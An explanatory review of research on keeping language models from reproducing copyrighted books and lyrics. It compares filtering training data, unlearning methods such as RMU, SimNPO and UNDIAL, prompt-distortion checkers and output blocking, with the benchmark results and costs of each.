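Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, pretrained pairs of models whose training data differed only by a small amount of inserted text. In each pair, the "standard" model trained on ordinary web pages, and the "perturbed" model trained on almost exactly the same pages in the same order, plus biographies, benchmark questions, passages from books and Wikipedia, and other texts. The models in the main pairs have about 1 billion or 8 billion weights and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

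The book passages are 1,000 characters long and come from Project Gutenberg. The researchers randomly chose whether each would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They also deleted web pages that closely matched the longer inserted texts, so that other copies wouldn't make the counts wrong.

Filtering out all the inserted text, as in the standard model, had no detectable effect on general ability. In the smaller pair trained on 500 billion tokens, the two models scored within one point of each other on six of seven multiple-choice benchmarks. On the seventh, a test of pronouns, the standard model scored 41% and the perturbed model 45%. With 100 billion tokens, the standard model scored higher, at 43% to 38%, so the difference is probably due to chance.

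The one possible sign of a loss is on Lambada, which uses passages from novels. The standard model's perplexity there was 3% higher in one pair and 4% higher in the other. Two pairs are too few to rule out chance, and the book passages were only part of the inserted text. All the inserted text made up 0.016% of the larger training collection, so the experiment can't show the effect of removing something the size of Books3.

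Wei and colleagues then tried to unlearn some passages from the 8-billion-weight perturbed model trained on 500 billion tokens. They used passages that had each appeared 256 times in training, all from little-read books. Half of these passages made up the forget set, and the model was supposed to keep the other half. They also tested the model on passages it had never trained on. Ideally, the resulting model would match the standard model on the forget set and the perturbed model on everything else.

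The researchers tested three unlearning methods (RMU, RR and SatImp) with a range of settings for each, but none made the model forget only the chosen passages. As the model forgot them, it also got worse at predicting the passages it should have kept and the ones it had never seen. The decline on unseen passages is almost certainly damage from the procedure, because a model doesn't need one obscure book to predict a page of another. Using the kept passages as the retain set, instead of text from Wikipedia, didn't solve the problem.

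This is the cleanest comparison of filtering and unlearning for book text learned in pretraining, and filtering did better. But few novels appear 256 times in a training collection, and knowledge a model has learned less thoroughly may be easier or harder to separate from the rest of what it knows.

### Paraphrases and the order of training

Another experiment in the suite helps explain why filtering can leave a work's facts in the model. Wei and colleagues inserted different paraphrases of each invented biography in place of the same number of exact copies. They gave the model only a person's name and had it pick facts, such as the person's university, from a list. For biographies inserted many times, the 8-billion-weight model trained on paraphrases did better than the one trained on exact copies. If novels work the same way, hundreds of differently worded reviews could teach a model a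 plot better than hundreds of copies of the book.

The result did not extend to benchmark questions. Models trained on paraphrased MMLU questions did no better than guessing on the originals.

The order of training also matters. Six extra models with 1 billion weights received the inserted texts during only one part of training. A model that received them in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end of training, while one that received them in the last quarter had memorized more than a model that received them throughout. A developer might therefore reduce copying by training on novels early, while keeping some of their other benefits. The experiment measured memorization, so it doesn't show whether those benefits would survive.

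### Using unlearning to estimate the value of books

A developer might hope to use unlearning to find out how much filtering would weaken a model, without another pretraining run. Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama 2 7B in *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models*. They unlearned 48 kinds of text, one at a time, using the same starting model and procedure, and took the change on each of the same 31 benchmarks as a measure of that text's influence.

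The procedure used gradient ascent on 2,000 samples of the chosen text. Whenever the model's perplexity on a sample of other text rose above its original level, the researchers paused the gradient ascent and retrained the model on other text until its perplexity recovered.

| Benchmark | Original model | Books unlearned | Wikipedia unlearned | Shell scripts unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCoRD (missing names in news articles) | 32.65 | 0.03 | 0.65 | 1.01 |
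| Lambada | 73.3 | 63.2 | 71.3 | 70.8 |
| RACE (middle-school reading comprehension) | 40.4 | 25.1 | 26.6 | 33.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 57.2 | 37.2 | 44.4 | 48.0 |
| Social IQA | 48.5 | 43.3 | 44.5 | 42.2 |
| PIQA | 78.2 | 73.0 | 72.4 | 77.8 |
| HellaSwag | 74.0 | 72.8 | 74.0 | 72.8 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 39.2 | 38.4 | 38.6 | 38.5 |

The fall in the ReCoRD score after unlearning books is probably damage from the unlearning procedure rather than evidence of the value of books. As the last column shows, unlearning shell scripts, which are short programs that give commands to an operating system, also reduced the score almost to zero, even though a model trained without them would hardly lose the ability to find a missing name in a news story.

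The Lambada and CommonsenseQA scores are stronger evidence that unlearning books in particular hurt performance. Unlearning books lowered the Lambada score more than unlearning any of the other 47 kinds of text. On CommonsenseQA, the model scored 46.7 after unlearning books, compared with about 60 after unlearning Wikipedia or shell scripts.

A model's Lambada score after unlearning doesn't show how a model trained without books would score. Gradient ascent on novels makes the model worse at predicting narrative prose, which Lambada tests. A model never trained on the novels could have learned to predict such prose from short stories, memoirs and web fiction. Without a retrained model for comparison, the experiment measures only the total drop in score and can't separate the effect of removing the novels from the damage done by gradient ascent.

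The stopping rule makes damage more likely. Zhao and colleagues cut the chosen text into short pieces, shuffled them, and measured the original model's perplexity on the result, which is how hard the text was to predict. They stopped unlearning when the model's perplexity on the real text reached that level. A model trained without books would still have learned English grammar, so it would predict a page of Dickens far better than the same words in random order. The rule therefore requires the model to forget more than it would if it were retrained without the books.

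In a trial run with mathematics articles from Wikipedia, perplexity on those articles rose from 5.6 to 28.1. It also roughly doubled on physics articles and rose by 12% on history articles, although the researchers describe history as unaffected.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that books, GitHub code and shell scripts have an especially broad influence on a model's abilities. That shell scripts are on this list is another reason to doubt that the method measures what the text contributed. The Mímir project trained a model further on fiction instead of unlearning it, and found that the average score was slightly lower with the fiction.

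### Choosing the text to unlearn

Most unlearning experiments start with a ready-made forget set. A copyright owner is more likely to name a song or a book, leaving the developer to find the text. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of text matters, using 4,616 songs from the Billboard charts and 50 books, mostly from Project Gutenberg.

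Researchers first measured how widely a work's wording spreads. In one collection of training text, 94% of the words in Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up" fell within matches of at least five words, and 56% within matches of at least 25. The matches came from at least 147 documents. Elsewhere, the researchers found the lyrics in a computer program, a newspaper report on a flash mob and a review of a sandwich.

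About 20% of the words in The Weeknd's "Red Terror" matched text in a collection that predates the song's release, because the song quotes a poem from 1910. A developer that deleted everything matching the lyrics would also delete the poem.

For the unlearning test, Jha and colleagues usually selected 50 works, mostly songs, that a model could partly reproduce. They counted a passage as reproducible if the model, given 100 characters, assigned a probability of at least 0.001 to the exact next 100. They built forget sets by searching two training collections, or by using the selected works' own text, including the exact passages in the test. They applied three unlearning methods to each forget set, always with the same retain set.

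UNDIAL trains the model to imitate a copy of itself that gives each real next token a lower score. The table averages results for three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. "General ability" is the average of six tests, including mathematics, reasoning, reading and programming.

| Source of the forget set | Method | Fewer reproducible passages, chosen works | Fewer reproducible passages, other works | General ability, in points |
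|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, large web collection | SimNPO | 10.5% | 18.7% | −0.2 |
| Keyword search, large web collection | UNDIAL | 98.2% | 83.5% | −1.3 |
| Keyword search, large web collection | RMU | 32.8% | 35.5% | −12.7 |
| Keyword search, smaller mixed collection | SimNPO | 6.8% | 20.1% | −0.6 |
| Keyword search, smaller mixed collection | UNDIAL | 92.9% | 86.5% | −5.3 |
| Keyword search, smaller mixed collection | RMU | 37.4% | 48.2% | −20.5 |
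| The works themselves | SimNPO | 100% | 84.9% | −5.1 |
| The works themselves | UNDIAL | 100% | 84.1% | +0.1 |
| The works themselves | RMU | 67.5% | 66.1% | −5.9 |

With UNDIAL, all three forget sets nearly stopped the copying of the chosen works, but the loss of general ability ranged from none to 5.3 points. The forget set built by searching the smaller collection did the most harm with both UNDIAL and RMU. That collection includes computer code, instructions and worked reasoning, so a keyword search for a lyric may have returned text that the model needed for other tasks. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by removing those documents from the forget set.

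The amount of text also varied. For Llama 3.1 8B, searching the large collection produced 2,901 passages, searching the smaller one produced 6,350, and the works themselves provided 8,513. More passages mean more changes to the weights. The amount of text can't be the whole explanation, though, because the largest forget set did the least harm to general ability with UNDIAL and RMU.

Whenever a method nearly eliminated copying of the chosen works, it also eliminated most copying of other works, which could include public-domain poems.

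Jha and colleagues also wrote 12,088 questions about the content of the works, such as where the Dursleys make Harry Potter sleep. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B scored 34.7% on these questions before unlearning. Unlearning the works' own text lowered its score by 21.9 points with SimNPO and by 5.2 points with UNDIAL. Both methods stopped the copying completely, so most of the factual loss under SimNPO was avoidable.

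Some of the losses may not be repeatable. SimNPO lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on BIG-Bench Hard by 37.6 points when the request covered 50 works, but by only 2.4 points when it covered 100. The larger request should have done at least as much harm. Jha and colleagues write that the gap in ability between methods persisted with 100 works, but for this model the gap between SimNPO and UNDIAL shrank from 9.6 points to 0.3. Running each version several times would show how much of the difference between methods is due to chance.

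### Leaving the weights alone

If changing the weights causes the damage, a developer can avoid it by leaving them as they are. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts*, instead use a small separate model to check each prompt. If a prompt seems to concern the removed material, the software distorts the prompt before the main model processes it. Other prompts go through unchanged.

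The distortion applies to the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens, and changes only the first number in each list. Let σ be its strength, and d(σ) the average gap between the model's scores with distorted prompts and the scores expected of a retrained reference model. The researchers try slightly higher and lower strengths, then update σ to

σ − η · [d(σ + μ) − d(σ − μ)] / (2μ),

where μ is the size of the trial change and η controls the size of the update. Suppose a reference model would score 30 on a quiz about a novel. The main model scores 38 at the higher strength and 42 at the lower one, so the gaps are 8 and 12, and the formula increases σ. The calculation uses only the model's outputs, which makes the method practical for very large models.

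A simpler system could refuse every flagged prompt. Liu and colleagues chose distortion because a model that had never trained on a work would rarely give a standard refusal. However, their method needs an estimate of how such a model would score. For multiple-choice questions, they suggest aiming for the score expected from random guessing. That would be too low for a famous novel, because a model retrained without it would still know many of the answers.

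"Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts" reports "nearly zero side effects" on general and closely related subjects, and applies its method to 100 models with 0.5 billion to 236 billion parameters. A low average loss of performance is to be expected, because the method distorts only the prompts that a classifier flags as being about the removed material. But the harmless prompts it flags by mistake could mostly be questions about a novel's film version or the author's other books, which general benchmarks hardly cover.

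The drawback is that all the knowledge stays in the model. Liu and colleagues assume that users can send prompts but can't access the weights. If a developer releases the weights, anyone can run the model without the checker. Liu and colleagues also assume that people trying to get around the checker will write prompts similar to those used to train it. Someone who describes a scene without naming the book or its characters might get past it.

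Checking the model's output also leaves its weights unchanged. Software can compare each new word with a list of protected texts and stop the model before a match becomes too long. The model could still discuss a novel's plot. But if the lyrics of "Red Terror" were on the list, the software might stop the model from quoting the 1910 poem.

### Cost and late requests

Filtering out a work after training requires pretraining the model again. Wei and colleagues needed 7,620 graphics-processor hours to train a model with 8 billion weights on 100 billion tokens. At the same rate, the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3 would take about 1.1 million hours. Repeating that for each author who objects would be impractical, so a filtering request made after training can only take effect in the next model.

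Unlearning takes much less computing than filtering. Jha and colleagues used only one or two processors at a time to change their models, although searching the training collections took all the memory of a large server. The developer also has to check for side effects after each removal. Output blocking is probably the fastest response, since the developer can retrain a small checker or add a text to a list, but the blocking software then has to run for as long as the model is in use.

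The table compares the three approaches for a developer that wants to remove particular works.

| | Filtering | Unlearning | Output blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collateral loss | Too small to detect for a few passages; can be larger when a whole kind of text goes | From almost none to complete collapse, depending on the method and the forget set; usually worst for related material | None in the weights; worse answers or refusals when the software flags a harmless request |
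| Completeness | Removes the copies the developer finds; facts and some wording can survive in substitute text | Can stop most copying, but traces often remain and the model may lose facts it should keep | Removes nothing from the model; fails if users can run the weights themselves |
| Cost | Low before training; a full pretraining run afterwards | Low for computing, higher for finding the text and testing the result | Low to set up, with a small continuing cost for each request |
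| Late requests | Must wait for the next model | Possible, but damage can build up | Quick to add |
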